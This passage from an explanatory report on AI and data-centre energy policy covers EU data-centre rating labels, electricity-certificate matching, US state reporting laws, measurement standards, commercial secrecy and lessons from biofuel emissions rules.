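The tech industry's lobby group in Brussels makes a related complaint, that the water grade could push operators towards cooling that uses more electricity (Peters, 2026, *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*). The table supports this. The group also thinks it unfair to hold data centres in Finland and southern Spain to the same standard. Whether it is unfair depends on the label's purpose, because a single scale is right for comparing two sites' overhead but is a poor measure of how well their operators run them.

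Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) raises the more basic problem that the label ignores how efficient the computers are. Suppose a site uses 10 megawatts for computing and 1.5 for overhead. Its PUE is 1.15, which earns an A. The operator then installs better servers that do the same work with 7 megawatts, and overhead falls to 1.3. The site uses 28% less electricity, but its PUE rises to 1.19 and its rating drops to a B.

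#### Annual or hourly electricity

The March draft would have counted clean-electricity certificates only if they came from the data centre's own electricity price zone. The July draft has two indicators instead. The basic one counts certificates from any connected zone and any hour. The stricter one counts them only if they come from new plants and are matched in time to the data centre's electricity use.

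The label for the hypothetical data centre with one solar farm could therefore show that it matched 100% of its electricity over the year but 42% by the hour, if the farm is new. The organisation behind the Greenhouse Gas Protocol is considering a similar pair of figures. Eurelectric's *Delegated Regulation on a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) questions whether the EU should require matching from one kind of customer at all. Eurelectric represents power companies that sell certificates, so its members gain from looser rules.

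### American surveys and state laws

National figures for data centres' energy use in the United States come mainly from a model. In 2020 Congress ordered an updated estimate, which Berkeley Lab produced from data on equipment shipments, without a compulsory count of what each site used.

The EIA, the government's energy statistics agency, can demand figures, but using that power can be difficult. In early 2024 it used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners, who also run warehouses full of computers, to report their electricity use. Miners sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

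States have mostly asked for information that helps them plan power lines and water supplies:

- **Texas** passed a law in 2025 covering new customers that want 75 megawatts or more. They must tell the utility if they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state, which should reduce the double counting that inflates forecasts.
- **Minnesota**, also in 2025, made developers of data centres that need more than 100 million gallons of water a year go through a state evaluation before they apply for a water permit.
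- **California's** legislature passed a bill requiring data centres to report their water use to their suppliers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying he was reluctant to impose such reporting without knowing how it would affect businesses and their customers.

None of these measures would show the footprint of a query, or even separate AI from other computing. That matters little for their purpose, because a water utility needs the site's total. The Water Foundation wants companies to publish projected and actual water use, and peak demand. By early 2026 dozens of cities and counties had passed moratoriums on new data centres without waiting for such data, and legislators in at least 11 states had introduced bills to impose them.

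### Technical standards

A law that requires companies to report an energy figure needs to specify a method, or they will choose their own. Luccioni and colleagues found in 2025 that no single standard existed for AI, although several bodies were working on one.

The Green Software Foundation, an industry-backed non-profit, has a general formula for software, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted in 2024:

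**carbon intensity = (energy × emission factor + share of hardware) ÷ functional unit**

This is close to the sum at the start of this subject, but it leaves out training. It uses local grid emissions, so a company can't lower its score by buying certificates. But whoever calculates the score chooses the functional unit, so one company could use a short prompt while a rival uses an hour of agent work. The foundation has since developed a version for AI.

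France's AFNOR published a guide to "frugal AI" in 2024, and Mistral used its method. Both the formula and the guide are voluntary. The AI Act also tells the Commission to ask Europe's standards bodies for ways to document and reduce AI's energy use. Arcep (2025), the French telecoms regulator, supports the idea and suggests a common framework for measuring AI's environmental impact. The Commission's own method was still at the study stage in 2026.

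### The case for keeping figures secret

Companies have a real reason to keep some of these numbers private. A competitor who knew a model's energy per token and the chips it ran on could estimate the model's size, its running cost and its maker's profit. Training energy gives a rough idea of how much a company spent on a model. Data-centre operators make a similar argument, and DLA Piper names commercial sensitivity as one of the main difficulties with the EU database.

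The argument is much weaker for totals and averages. Google published an energy figure of 0.24 Wh for its median prompt without naming the model. Meta reported that training Llama 4 Scout, an open model, used 3,500 MWh. Luccioni and colleagues point out that food companies list their ingredients and still compete. The comparison isn't perfect, since an ingredients list doesn't give the recipe, but it suggests a compromise.

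The EU's form already uses a range for model size. The AI Office gets the number of parameters to two significant figures, while firms that build on the model get a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. The Commission could treat energy the same way and publish the range. A range for each type of task would be even better, and Garland and Heneghan also want companies to disclose energy by task.

### How far the biofuel precedent applies

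Most of the AI rules have a counterpart among the ways regulators dealt with land-use emissions from biofuels.

| AI rule | Nearest biofuel rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act energy documentation | EU directive of 2015, with land-use values for information only | the biofuel values were public and the same for every producer |
| EU data-centre labels | EU directive of 2018, with its high-risk category | a bad grade does not yet restrict anything |
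| Planned EU minimum standards for data centres | the pass mark in the US fuel mandate | they would apply to buildings, not to AI models |
| No box for inference energy | the US tax credit that excludes land use | no payment depends on the omission |
| Two certificate indicators on the EU label | CORSIA's formula for two models | the label keeps the two results apart |

AI disclosure rules do not yet have a close equivalent to the fixed default value in California's biofuel rules. The AI Act lets a company that lacks data make its own estimate.

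None of these rules bars an AI model for using too much energy, but there are limits on data centres. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 set a maximum PUE of 1.2 for those that open from July 2026. The Commission is also preparing EU-wide minimum standards, with a consultation open until 14 December 2026 and a proposal planned for the second quarter of 2027. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) reports that the supporting study runs for 24 months from early 2026, well past the proposal's due date. The Commission may therefore have to choose its thresholds before it has all the evidence, as American and Californian regulators did with ethanol.

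Australia may go further by making companies pay for clean electricity, not just report where theirs came from. Its electricity rule-maker, the AEMC, advised ministers in July 2026 that data centres should hand over certificates from new renewable plants to offset the power they use.

The biggest difference from biofuels is that much of AI's footprint can be metered. An AI company can measure the power its servers draw, as Google has done. OpenAI could quickly settle most of the disagreement about the energy of a ChatGPT query by publishing its own measurements. Ethanol companies had no equivalent figure to disclose for land use, because nobody could measure it directly and researchers had to rely on models.

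Metering can't settle how to divide training among queries, whether a contract caused a solar farm to be built, or what people would have done without the chatbot. These questions are as hard as estimating indirect land-use change, and the EU's AI rules mostly avoid them by requiring physical quantities such as megawatt-hours and litres. The label's new-plant indicator comes closest to measuring what a purchase changed, but it is based only on when the plant was built. A rule that rewarded AI companies for emissions their products supposedly prevent would create the same accounting problems as biofuel rules.

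Money could also change how companies treat the figures. Every gram of emissions assigned to ethanol was worth cents per gallon, so producers fought over the numbers. A company gains little today from reporting a low number on a confidential form. A good grade on a data-centre label could matter more, because Linklaters expects banks and public buyers to use the labels. Lobbying over the definitions has already started, although no site has a grade yet.

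AI figures also go out of date much faster than biofuel figures. The IEA says energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. California's default of 30 g for corn ethanol lasted six years, but a default for an AI query might be badly wrong after one year.

A default could still be useful if companies could replace it. A regulator could assign a deliberately high energy figure per million tokens to every model whose energy use is undisclosed, update the figure each year, and let a company substitute its own audited meter readings. California already accepts biofuel producers' own figures for the energy their distilleries use.
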